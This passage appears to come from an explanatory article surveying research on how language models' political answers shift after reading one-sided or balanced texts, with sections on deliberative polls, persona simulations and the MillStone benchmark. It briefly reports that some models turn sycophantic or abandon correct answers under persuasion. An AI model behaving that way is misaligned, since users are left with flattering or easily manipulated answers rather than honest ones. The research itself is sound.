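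GPT-5's 10% after reading looks unimpressive against those figures, but the research task offers a rough substitute for the missing control. The models answered the same questions after both tasks, so random variation should affect both about equally. GPT-5 changed only 2% of its stated positions after research, so its answers to these questions must have been fairly steady, and chance probably doesn't explain the 15% that changed after conservative reading. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27% after reading the conservative texts and 10% after researching the same titles, which also points to a real effect.

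After reading the progressive texts, however, Claude changed 9% of its positions, compared with 11% after researching them. There is no sign that a progressive book affected Claude more than a second round of questions might have. Grok 4 responded more to reading than to research for both conservative titles (34% versus 13%) and progressive ones (20% versus 9%).

Many of the changes in action look like noise. In both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed at least 18% of its decisions after each title, whatever the author's politics. If reading Marx, reading Burke and searching the web for either of them all change about a quarter of a model's decisions, the most likely explanation is that those decisions were already unstable. Grok 4 is the exception. It changed 48% of its actions after conservative reading, 17% after progressive reading and 21% after research on the conservative titles, which is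 unlikely to be random variation.

Changing the wording of a question can also reverse an answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms in otherwise matched questions, and models with public weights changed sides in 16.9% of the comparisons, compared with 4.2% for the three closed models. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only how models were prompted altered the stance of the steadiest of nine models on 5 of 24 issues, and that of a Mistral model on 19. The steadiest was Grok-3-mini, an earlier relative of the model that moved most in Geng and colleagues' reading experiment, so a model whose stance is stable under rephrasing may still shift easily after reading a book.

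Geng and colleagues used one statement for and one against each policy. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) argues that a single answer to a political question counts as a stable belief only if it stays the same when the question is reworded. That standard should apply equally to answers given before and after the reading. Asking each question in several forms both times would give a fairer estimate of drift.

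The paper also leaves open how long the effect lasts. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the reading, with the text still in the context. Their experiment doesn't show whether a political book would still influence an assistant's answers after fifty messages about cooking, or whether a reply from the other side would undo that influence.

These gaps make comparison with people difficult. The differences of 6 or 7 points among the Fox News viewers who switched to CNN were net shifts. Grok 4's 27% includes every change of side, in either direction, when the model had to pick a side with the reading material still in its context.

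### What newer models do

All six models are now out of date, and no direct replication on their successors seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest follow-up is *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026), which compared the same decision with and without a short passage before it. The prompt didn't include an instruction to agree with the passage.

Their tests of newer commercial models used everyday choices in organisations, such as whether to check work again before sending it out. Before some choices the model read about defects and delays, and before others it read about things going smoothly. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the less cautious option 41% of the time with no passage, about 1% after reading about problems and 83% after reading that things went well. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 50% to below 1% after reading about problems. A story about defects is arguably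 some reason to check again, even if it concerns another case, but these are very large changes for a single passage, and they occurred in models much newer than Geng and colleagues' six.

To test opinions, Zheng and colleagues had models read real Reddit passages on buying versus renting a home, wind versus nuclear power, and remote versus office work. They ran this test on only five models, all with public weights. But the models also read neutral passages, some on the topic and some on something else, as controls that the book experiment lacks.

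Compared with a neutral passage on the same topic, an opinion in favour of nuclear power raised the probability of choosing it by 27 percentage points, and an opinion in favour of wind raised that choice by 13. The effects for housing were 23 points for buying and 32 for renting. For work they were 12 and 16, with margins of error that included zero. Neutral passages on housing and energy moved the choices by less than three points on average, so most of the change in those two areas came from the opinion rather than from having more text to read.

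Even an unrelated passage can make a model more likely to accept false claims. In another of their experiments, models judged false statements about wind energy, such as the claim that the oil in a turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours. They accepted such statements 14% of the time on average, but 28% of the time after a passage about some other activity. Their acceptance of true statements stayed at 89%. The published example of such a passage doesn't mention turbines, but it resembles the false claim because it describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox kept needing a complete oil change. Anyone who repeats the book experiment will need to choose the control text carefully.

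Geng suggests in the AIhub article that more capable models often show larger shifts. The reading results support this only weakly, because the four commercial models come from four different companies and differ in many ways besides capability.

*Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of models. The researchers showed each model four political questions with answers from one side before asking a new question. Larger and newer models followed the examples more reliably, especially on economic issues, while small and older ones moved little or erratically. System prompts that assigned a left-wing or right-wing role had much less effect on most models. But when the researchers reworded the test questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways, so some of the apparent movement may depend on how the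 questions were worded.

Temkit's results weakly suggest the opposite. GPT-5.2 was about half as susceptible to the conversation's history as the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano, though the differences between small and large Claude models were too slight to mean much. The two experiments may be compatible, since a more capable model could be better both at working out which political outlook a set of examples represents and at ignoring a run of irrelevant answers.

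A long political exchange doesn't by itself push a model to one side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four stages of role-play in twenty scenarios and scored their politics at each stage on a scale from −100 to +100. The average change from start to finish was 0.6 points. The largest was again in a Grok model, which became more conservative by 8.4 points. The scenarios didn't include the seven conservative books that Geng and colleagues used, so the result is closer to a control that their study lacked than to a contradiction of their findings.

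*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) more cleanly separates the effect of repeated questioning from that of reading other views. The researchers assigned each simulated participant a side on a contested policy and measured its stance over repeated rounds. In the five models they tested without discussion, every participant kept its side for 20 rounds. When participants could read and answer one another, the opposing camps stayed apart in GPT-4.1, stayed partly apart in Claude Sonnet 5, and dissolved in GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models in which the camps dissolved were newer than those in which they persisted. The experiment differs from one-sided reading by an assistant because the participants started from assigned positions rather than the assistant's own baseline, and they met arguments from more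 than one side.

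## Balanced briefings: deliberative polls and the same test on models

Most of the partisan reading in the experiments so far came from one side. A deliberative poll tests what happens when people hear both sides. It surveys a random sample of the public before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion, to learn what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Stanford political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, and researchers have recently begun to use his polls to test language models.

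### How a deliberative poll works

The organisers survey the sample in the ordinary way before anyone has seen the project's material. They then give participants a briefing that sets out the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks the briefing for balance and accuracy.

The participants then gather in one place, usually for a long weekend. The organisers assign them at random to small groups, and a moderator leads each group through the competing arguments. The groups also agree on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again in private.

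Unlike a jury, the groups don't vote or try to reach agreement, so the poll measures changes in individual opinions. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without seeing the briefing or joining the discussions.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a national deliberative poll called America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the voters and a control group of 844 from a nationally representative panel. From Thursday to Sunday, the voters in Dallas discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 policy proposals before and after the event, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

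Fishkin and his co-authors focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican were closer together on 22 of the 26. The table shows the averages for seven of them.

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
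|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 | 9.25 | 4.64 | 6.11 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 | 1.84 | 7.52 | 5.72 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
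| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 | 7.94 | 3.50 | 2.96 |

In every row, both parties' averages moved in the same direction, and the gap usually narrowed because one party moved much further. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democrats became more firmly opposed. On the savings bond, Democrats moved further, with their support falling from 62% to 21%. On the Green New Deal, one of the exceptions, the gap widened slightly.

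People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Regression to the mean would account for some of that, but it would affect the control group too, and the movement was still statistically significant on all 26 when Fishkin and colleagues compared the two groups.

Feelings about the other party changed even more. On a 0-to-100 warmth scale, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings moved by less than a point. Compared with the control group, the gap between ratings of one's own party and the other narrowed by 10 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In Levy's Facebook experiment, subscribing to opposing news outlets narrowed the gap by less than one point.

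The participants with the most extreme policy views warmed the most. Republicans who had given extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 questions rated Democrats 24 points higher after the weekend. But there were only ten of them, and their average rating had started at 5 out of 100, so it could hardly have fallen.

### What lasted and what faded

The changes in policy opinion had mostly disappeared within a year. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend, and twice more around that year's presidential election (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). They combined opinions on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

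| Issue | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

In July, some scores still differed slightly from the starting scores, but these differences seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly. Fishkin and his co-authors point out that participants had gone back to their usual friends and news sources during an especially bitter campaign. They argue that the fading does not defeat the purpose of the poll, which is to learn what the public thinks while the arguments are fresh.

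Other effects lasted longer. Ten months later, participants were more likely than the control group to say their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, which the weekend had not covered. Later in the campaign, they reported following it more closely.

The most striking difference was in how people planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6% and 40.8% in the control group. Some of that difference probably existed before the weekend. Participants had started a third of a point more liberal on the policy score, and were more likely to have a degree and less likely to be white.

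To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict each participant's vote from what they knew about them in 2019. The predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among people slightly left of centre. Even so, the change in policy opinions over the weekend explained only about 2 percentage points of extra support for Biden. If the weekend changed votes by much more than that, it did so in some other way.

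### Does the setting produce the result?

Results from deliberative polls are a poor guide to what happens when people argue about politics at home or online, because hardly anyone spends a weekend discussing trade policy with a moderator and a panel of experts. Fishkin accepts that ordinary political talk may well polarize people. He defends the artificial conditions as the point of the exercise, because they give participants a reason to weigh arguments they would otherwise never hear.

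The conditions can be somewhat simpler. A later America in One Room, on democratic reform, took place online and lasted 12 hours in all. According to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, an interview with the organisers, the share of participants dissatisfied with American democracy fell from 72% to 54%.

A moderator might also steer a group, perhaps without meaning to. The organisers train moderators to give no hint of their own views, and after the Dallas weekend more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that theirs had tried to influence the group. This suggests that moderators did not push openly, but people may not notice a subtle nudge. Stronger evidence against steering is that participants moved left on immigration and right on the economy, which a consistent tilt in the briefing or the moderation would not easily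 produce.

Other members of the group can exert pressure too. Groups of like-minded people often talk themselves into more extreme positions, and confident or better-educated members may pull everyone else towards their own views. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for these patterns in 21 deliberative polls. They treated each small group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, which gave them 2,601 cases. If a group's average support on a scale from 0 to 1 is A₁ before discussion and A₂ afterwards, its polarisation is

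(A₂ − A₁) × S

where S is 1 for a group that started above the midpoint and −1 for a group that started below it. A positive result means that the group moved towards the extreme it was already nearer to. A group that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 scores +0.1, and so does one that goes from 0.4 to 0.3.

On average, groups moved very slightly towards the middle, and their members' opinions became very slightly more alike. If anything, the groups moved away from the views of their more advantaged members. Fishkin co-wrote this study too, so it is not an outside check on his method. Averages over 21 polls also can't rule out that some groups in Dallas came under pressure.

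People who are willing to give up a weekend for politics may also be unusually willing to change their minds. Before the weekend, participants and the control group gave almost identical answers about whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons or were thinking clearly. The two groups also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions. These similarities make it less likely that the organisers had recruited mostly natural moderates, but participants may still have been unusually open to persuasion.

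### Reading or talking

Participants in a deliberative poll read a balanced briefing and discuss it with each other, while an assistant given a balanced briefing only reads it. Any comparison between people and assistants therefore depends partly on whether people change their minds because of the reading or the discussion.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2002 deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes how participants discussed two local questions, whether to expand an airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half the groups started with the airport and half with revenue sharing, and everyone answered a survey between the two discussions. By then, all 133 participants had received the briefing on both subjects, but each had discussed only one.

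*Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by the randomised-trial research network J-PAL, reports that people who discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions dramatically, while those who only received the briefing did not change theirs at all. Discussing the airport had a smaller effect, probably because people already knew the arguments. The region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned revenue sharing only seven times.

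People who receive a briefing may not read it, though. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared discussion with careful reading by giving 402 Americans the same information about immigration policy. One group discussed it online, and another worked through the same material and trade-offs alone, in a survey that made it hard to skip ahead. A control group could ignore the material.

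Across nine kinds of outcome, including satisfaction, knowledge and trust, guided reading raised scores by 3.3 percentage points on average and discussion by 5.8. People who took part in discussions were more likely to say they had changed their minds, but they learned no more facts than those who read alone. Neither group became detectably less angry about immigration. Most of these outcomes are self-reported benefits, so they don't show how far anyone's policy positions moved.

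Minozzi and colleagues also cite a study of a citizens' jury in which attitudes changed most before the formal discussions began, although the study had no control group. Careful reading probably explains some of the change, but the New Haven result suggests that handing people a balanced document may change their attitudes very little. Fishkin and his co-authors also included discussion because they feared that information alone might backfire among partisans. The replications described earlier give little support to that fear.

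### The same briefings given to model personas

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, turned America in One Room into a test for language models. Researchers increasingly use models in place of survey respondents. They describe an imaginary person, or persona, to the model, ask for that person's opinion, and repeat this for hundreds of personas. A government that wanted to know how the public would react to new information could show the information to personas instead of people. Wali and Tayyab tested whether personas change their minds as people do.

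They built 526 personas, one for each participant in Dallas, from 13 facts that included party, age, education, income and state. The model answered each question in character with a number from 0 to 10. It then answered again with a briefing placed before the question, without seeing its earlier answer. For a question *x*, a persona *z* and a briefing *c*, they measured

Δ = answer(x, z, c) − answer(x, z, ∅)

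which is the comparison used to define drift, except that a persona is present on both sides.

The full test had 72 questions, including 47 about policy and five about the other party, which Wali and Tayyab call the outgroup. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of them as all 526 personas, and the other three models answered 20 as 100 personas.

Wali and Tayyab sorted the results into four outcomes. A model matches people if it moves in the same direction by a similar amount, overshoots if it moves much farther in that direction, reverses if it moves the opposite way, and is rigid if it hardly moves. The table shows the average change on the five questions about the other party. A positive number means more hostility.

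| Who answered | Change in hostility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People in Dallas | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

No model matched the human change. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on four of the five hostility questions but on only 12 of the 47 policy questions. That contrast is suggestive at best because there were so few hostility questions, and it is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

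The human average was only −0.21 because most individual changes cancelled out. A typical participant's answer to one of these questions changed by about two points, up or down. By contrast, 97% of DeepSeek V3's answers changed by less than a point.

### The pasta and chess control

As a control on GPT-5.1 and Gemini, Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models.

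The control supports their conclusion that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal. It also shows that a 0.75-point fall in hostility is no sign that a model has weighed anybody's arguments, since an article about pasta produced a fall of that size. Relative to the irrelevant articles, the briefing lowered Gemini's score by 0.61 points, less than half of the −1.36 in the table, and raised GPT-5.1's by 1.25. Nobody knows how much of the apparent moderation in Claude and Llama would remain after the same subtraction.

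The wording of the questions may explain part of this. The model had to say whether statements such as "They just don't know enough" described "those people", without being told who those people were. In the original survey, according to the follow-up by Fishkin and colleagues, the questions concerned people "who disagree with you strongly". A political briefing gives the model several opponents that "those people" could refer to, whereas a text about chess gives it no obvious ones.

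When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party in the question, the effects were smaller. For the Democratic and Republican personas, Gemini's change shrank from about −1.5 to −0.34, close to the human figure, and GPT-5.1's from about +0.4 to +0.24. Much of Gemini's overshoot therefore seems to come from an ambiguous question.

### Do the personas follow a stereotype?

Wali and Tayyab explain the failures as "self-sycophancy", in which a model gives the answer that fits its stereotype of the persona rather than one meant to please the user. GPT-5.1's results partly fit this explanation. When the questions named a party, its personas became more critical of the other party (+0.24) and much less critical of their own (−1.09), as a stereotypical partisan would.

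Gemini's results fit less well. Wali and Tayyab say it follows a stereotype of people who favour their own party, but its score on the questions about the persona's own party rose by 0.42. A higher score on most of these questions means more criticism, so its personas seem to have become more critical of their own party. GPT-5.1's independents are also a difficulty because they have no opposing party, yet their hostility rose by 0.69 points, more than that of Democrats (0.37) or Republicans (0.41).

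Simulated discussion did not make the models' changes match the human change. When the personas also read replies from other simulated participants, GPT-5.1's change fell from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the human direction, but Gemini's overshoot grew from about 6.5 times the human change to 18 times.

### How fair the comparison with people is

The human average in the table is less reliable than it looks, because agreeing with one of the five statements, "They have good reasons; there just are better ones on the other side", shows more respect for opponents. Wali and Tayyab note this but average the item with the others without reversing it. People's agreement with it rose by 1.01 points, which cancels much of their drop in hostility on the other four. Reversing the item changes the human average from −0.21 to −0.62 and Gemini's to −1.31, so Gemini's drop is about twice the human one instead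 of 6.5 times. GPT-5.1 still moves in the wrong direction, at +0.53.

The same people's feelings changed even more on a different measure. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 13 or 14 points out of 100, equivalent to 1.3 or 1.4 on a ten-point scale, and the scores for Gemini, Claude and Llama all moved by roughly that much. Warmth towards a party is not the same as an opinion of how well its supporters think, but the comparison shows that whether the models "overshoot" depends heavily on which question is used.

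GPT-5.1's reversal also looks milder given its starting point. Before the briefing, its personas gave an average rating of 4.47 to the statement that those people believe some untrue things, while real participants gave 7.67. Afterwards, the averages were 4.93 and 7.37. The personas had become more hostile and the participants less so, but the participants were still much more hostile than the personas.

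Another difference is that the people in Dallas had spent a weekend in discussion, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge, while the models only read. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the warmer feelings largely to contact with members of the other party on equal terms, which no document provides. In New Haven, participants who had the briefing but had not yet discussed it did not change their opinions on revenue sharing. If reading alone would also have left the Dallas participants' hostility unchanged, DeepSeek V3, the model labelled rigid, would match people best.

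The models had little chance to deliberate even privately. They had to reply with only a number, and Wali and Tayyab turned off GPT-5.1's option to reason before answering. When the researchers let Gemini reason step by step, it no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the five questions, but it still overshot. They also did not repeat the baseline to see how much the answers varied from run to run. Newer models have since replaced all five.

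For political drift, the experiment's biggest limitation is its use of personas. A model asked how a Republican homeowner in Texas would respond to a briefing is predicting someone else's answer. It could correctly predict that she would become more committed to her view, while its own answer to the same question stayed the same or moved the other way. In the only run without a persona, which was small, Gemini answered a single question 99 times. The experiment therefore provides substantial evidence about the risks of replacing survey respondents with models, but almost no evidence about whether a balanced briefing changes an assistant's own position.

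### Deliberation as a standard for chatbots

Deliberative polls can also help us judge how assistants influence their users' opinions. An assistant that changes someone's mind about a tax may have informed her or manipulated her, and people who disagree about the tax will often disagree about which it did. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing the change with how opinions shift in a deliberative poll on the same question. Both sides might accept the poll as a fair process even if they dislike its result.

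The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and used 65 proposals from four earlier polls, including the original America in One Room. Each participant gave opinions on one group of proposals before and after chatting with one of six models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel as a control. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

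Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction after a chat as it had in the polls. The association was statistically significant both for the proposals on American politics and for a separate set about how chatbots should behave. It did not appear among people who chatted about travel, so the content of the policy conversations seems to explain it. The six models differed little in their effects, although users liked some much more than others.

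In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the chats it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. Opinions overall also became more spread out, though the increase was not significantly larger than in the control group.

A model can match the polls' change in average opinion without narrowing the gap between the parties. Suppose Democrats start at 8 on a proposal and Republicans at 4, with equal numbers of each. If a deliberative poll moves Republicans to 6 and leaves Democrats at 8, average opinion rises by one point and the gap halves. A chatbot that moves everyone up by one point raises the average by the same amount, but the gap stays at four points.

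Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, because a chatbot is more likely than a stranger from the other party to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this. The chats also lacked the other parts of a deliberative poll, such as a balanced briefing, rival experts and a weekend with opponents, and the absence of any of these could explain the difference.

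The standard has limits. Experts still have to choose what goes into a poll's briefing, and a well-informed model might sometimes move people in a better direction than the poll did, so Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to reproduce poll results. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, the subject on which people in Dallas had changed their minds the most, because the relevant facts had changed since 2019.

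## How assistants respond to mixtures of opposing arguments

A test of how balanced reading affects an assistant's own position has to leave out personas and control the proportion of arguments from each side. *MillStone* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that meets both requirements. It gives a model arguments for and against a disputed claim in known proportions and records which side the model takes.

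### The MillStone test

The 107 issues come from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on American controversies. Some are political, such as gun control, but many are not, such as whether golf is a sport. The site supplied 517 arguments in favour and 498 against, all written by people and none aimed at language models.

Each model answered under four kinds of conditions: after reading no arguments (the baseline), arguments from one side only, three arguments from one side and one from the other, or equal numbers from both sides. Even when the numbers were equal, one side's arguments may have been longer or stronger.

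ProCon's questions are sometimes leading, so Triedman and Shmatikov used a model to rewrite each one into six neutral versions. These formed three pairs, and the versions in each pair differed only in which position came first. The model being tested had to choose A or B and answered each version 15 times, giving 90 answers per issue for each set of conditions.

The study tested five models on all 107 issues. To save money, it tested four models from OpenAI and xAI on only ten, chosen because the first five disagreed about them most. Those ten excluded issues that Claude Opus 4 mostly refused to answer, such as gun control and reparations for slavery, but included the future of the penny and fighting in hockey. The comparison of all nine models therefore provides little evidence about the most heated political questions.

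Newer models have replaced all nine. Triedman and Shmatikov last revised the paper in September 2025, and no rerun on newer models seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### The open-mindedness score

Let p₀ be the share of a model's answers in favour of a proposal at baseline, and p_c the share after it reads a set of arguments *c*. The open-mindedness score for one issue is

(100 / 9) × Σ w_c × |p_c − p₀| × F_c

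F_c is 1 if the model's most common answer has changed sides since the baseline, and 0 if it hasn't. The weight w_c is 3 for balanced arguments, 2 for a three-to-one mixture and 1 for one-sided arguments. The three-to-one and one-sided sets each come in two versions, one favouring each side, so the weights add up to 9.

Suppose 67% of a model's baseline answers favour a proposal, and 14% do after it reads three arguments against and one in favour. The most common answer has changed, so this term is 2 × 0.53 × 1 = 1.06, which adds 11.8 points to the score for that issue. The paper defines p as the share of the most common answer, which would make the difference 0.19, but its worked example uses the share in favour. A model's overall score is its average across issues.

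| Model | All 107 issues | Ten most disputed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.19 | 6.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Grok 3 mini | | 5.67 |

To score 100, a model would have to abandon its original side even after reading arguments solely for that side, so these scores are not as low as they may look. A model that always gave the same answer before reading, switched to whichever side had more arguments and kept its original view when the numbers were equal would score 33. Like the flip rate, the score does not count shifts that leave the model's usual answer unchanged.

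Grok 3 scored 39% above the median of the nine models and 13% above GPT-4o mini. (The paper's text also gives larger gaps, which don't match its table.) Grok 3 mini scored lowest, so models from the same company can differ widely.

### How far a single argument can move the answer

On average, the models' answers moved towards the side with more arguments, roughly in proportion to that side's share. Claude 3.5 Haiku started evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Three-to-one mixtures had weaker effects, with 93% support when most arguments were in favour and 59% opposition when most were against.

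On individual issues, the change could be much more abrupt. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, in 100% of its answers after reading only arguments against it. When three of the four arguments were against the law and one was in favour, opposition fell to 6.7%. For eight of the nine models, a single dissenting argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue, but the issues differed from model to model. The average is therefore a poor predictor of what one extra document will do in a particular conversation.

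### Refusals that disappear

Before reading any arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side more than 30% of the time on 19 of the 107 issues. It refused 83% of the time on gun control, 77% on American socialism, 74% on reparations for slavery and 69% on sanctuary cities (places that limit cooperation with federal immigration enforcement). Other models almost never refused. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 not to answer questions about its political views.

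The refusals almost disappeared once the context contained any arguments, even balanced ones. So developers can't assume that a model that declines to take sides when given only a question will also decline after a web search. Perhaps the arguments made the task look like judging a debate instead of stating a political opinion, but the benchmark did not test this. The prompt also required the model to choose, so Opus 4 might have stayed neutral more often under a less insistent prompt.

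Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, tested five models with public weights on 30 political, historical and religious questions. After one-sided arguments, the models often gave fewer neutral answers, which included refusals and replies that gave both views. But when the prompt presented the arguments as a dialogue in which the model had already agreed with each of them, Mistral 7B's share of neutral answers rose from 30% to 80%.

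### Movement against the argument

MillStone also recorded cases in which one-sided arguments moved a model's answers away from the side the arguments supported. Among the five models that answered on every issue, only Llama 3.1 405B had no such cases.

| Model | Shifts against the argument | Average size (percentage points) | Roughly how many answers in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 26 | 3.0 | 3 |
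| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 2.9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 6.1 | 5 or 6 |

That makes 46 shifts out of 1,070 opportunities (five models, 107 issues and two sides), or about 4%.

Triedman and Shmatikov attribute Opus 4's high count to its refusals. Suppose a model answers in favour 5 times in 100, answers against 20 times, and refuses 75 times. After reading only arguments against, it stops refusing and answers 10 times in favour and 90 times against. Support rose from 5% to 10%, so this counts as a shift against the argument. But among the answers that took a side, support fell from 20% to 10%.

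Most of the other shifts are small enough to be noise. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average shift is one answer in 90, no more than the random variation in the moral-choice tests described earlier.

The largest shift was in Llama 3.1 8B, whose support for banning TikTok rose by 12.2 points, or 11 answers in 90, after it read only arguments against a ban. A shift that large would be unlikely to occur by chance if the 90 answers were independent, but they came from only six versions of the question. Many baseline shares in the paper are exactly 83.3% or 16.7%, as expected if one version always produces the opposite answer to the other five. A change in the answers to a single version could therefore account for the whole TikTok shift.

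The test could also have missed some movement of this kind, because in 39% of the combinations of model and issue, at least 95% of the baseline answers were already on one side. Opposing arguments could hardly have pushed those answers further towards that side.

### Other evidence of backfire

Experiments with longer or better-controlled arguments have found little backfire either. In Cisneros-Velarde's study, answers opposing the arguments increased in only one version, by one question for Mistral 7B.

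In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four older models arguments about the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire. The models' answers, scored from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), mostly moved in the direction of the arguments. The clearest exception was Llama 3.2, whose average rose from −0.31 to 0.07 after it read arguments against the statements. The variance of its scores also more than halved, so it may have been giving milder answers instead of moving away from the arguments. When the arguments came in a follow-up message, its average fell as expected, from −0.29 to −0.62.

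Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims. They varied the source from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and the evidence from a small pilot study to a large trial. The models revised their views of exaggerated claims but barely changed their views of clearly false ones, and the challenges did not consistently backfire.

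Some newer models may have the opposite weakness of being too easily persuaded. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models on factual questions they had answered correctly. After reading a coherent argument for a wrong answer, they switched to it between 17.5% and 97.3% of the time, depending on the model.

The best evidence of real backfire in a recent model comes from short nudges. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* tested cues such as a sentence claiming that people in a survey preferred one option. On choices about which group of people to save, 17.7% of the cues with a statistically significant effect moved the model away from the option the cue favored, compared with 10.5% on a test of stereotypes and 0.2% on everyday dilemmas. With reasoning switched off, about three-quarters of the significant effects on GPT-5.2 in the first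 two tests went against the cue, while DeepSeek V3.2 almost never moved against it.

Vague hearsay and survey claims backfired most often, so the model may be resisting an obvious attempt to steer it. If so, its reaction resembles the limited cases in which arguments backfire on people because they distrust the source. Wali and Tayyab had also switched off reasoning in their study, where GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile after a balanced briefing, but the two tasks are too different to show a common cause.

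A model can also become more confident in its position without changing sides. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that debating models were about 73% confident on average and adjusted poorly to opposition. In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), models debated which move to make in strategy games such as Nim, and a move most initially favoured gained support whether or not it was the best one. *Martingale Score* (2025), however, found that debate reduced entrenchment compared with step-by-step reasoning by a single model. The studies used different tasks and measures, and none shows what happens when an assistant reads opposing political texts.

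### Why equal room does not mean equal influence

The order in which two opposing texts appear affects the assistant's answer. MillStone shuffled its arguments so that order effects would tend to cancel out over many trials, but a user sees only one answer, based on one order.

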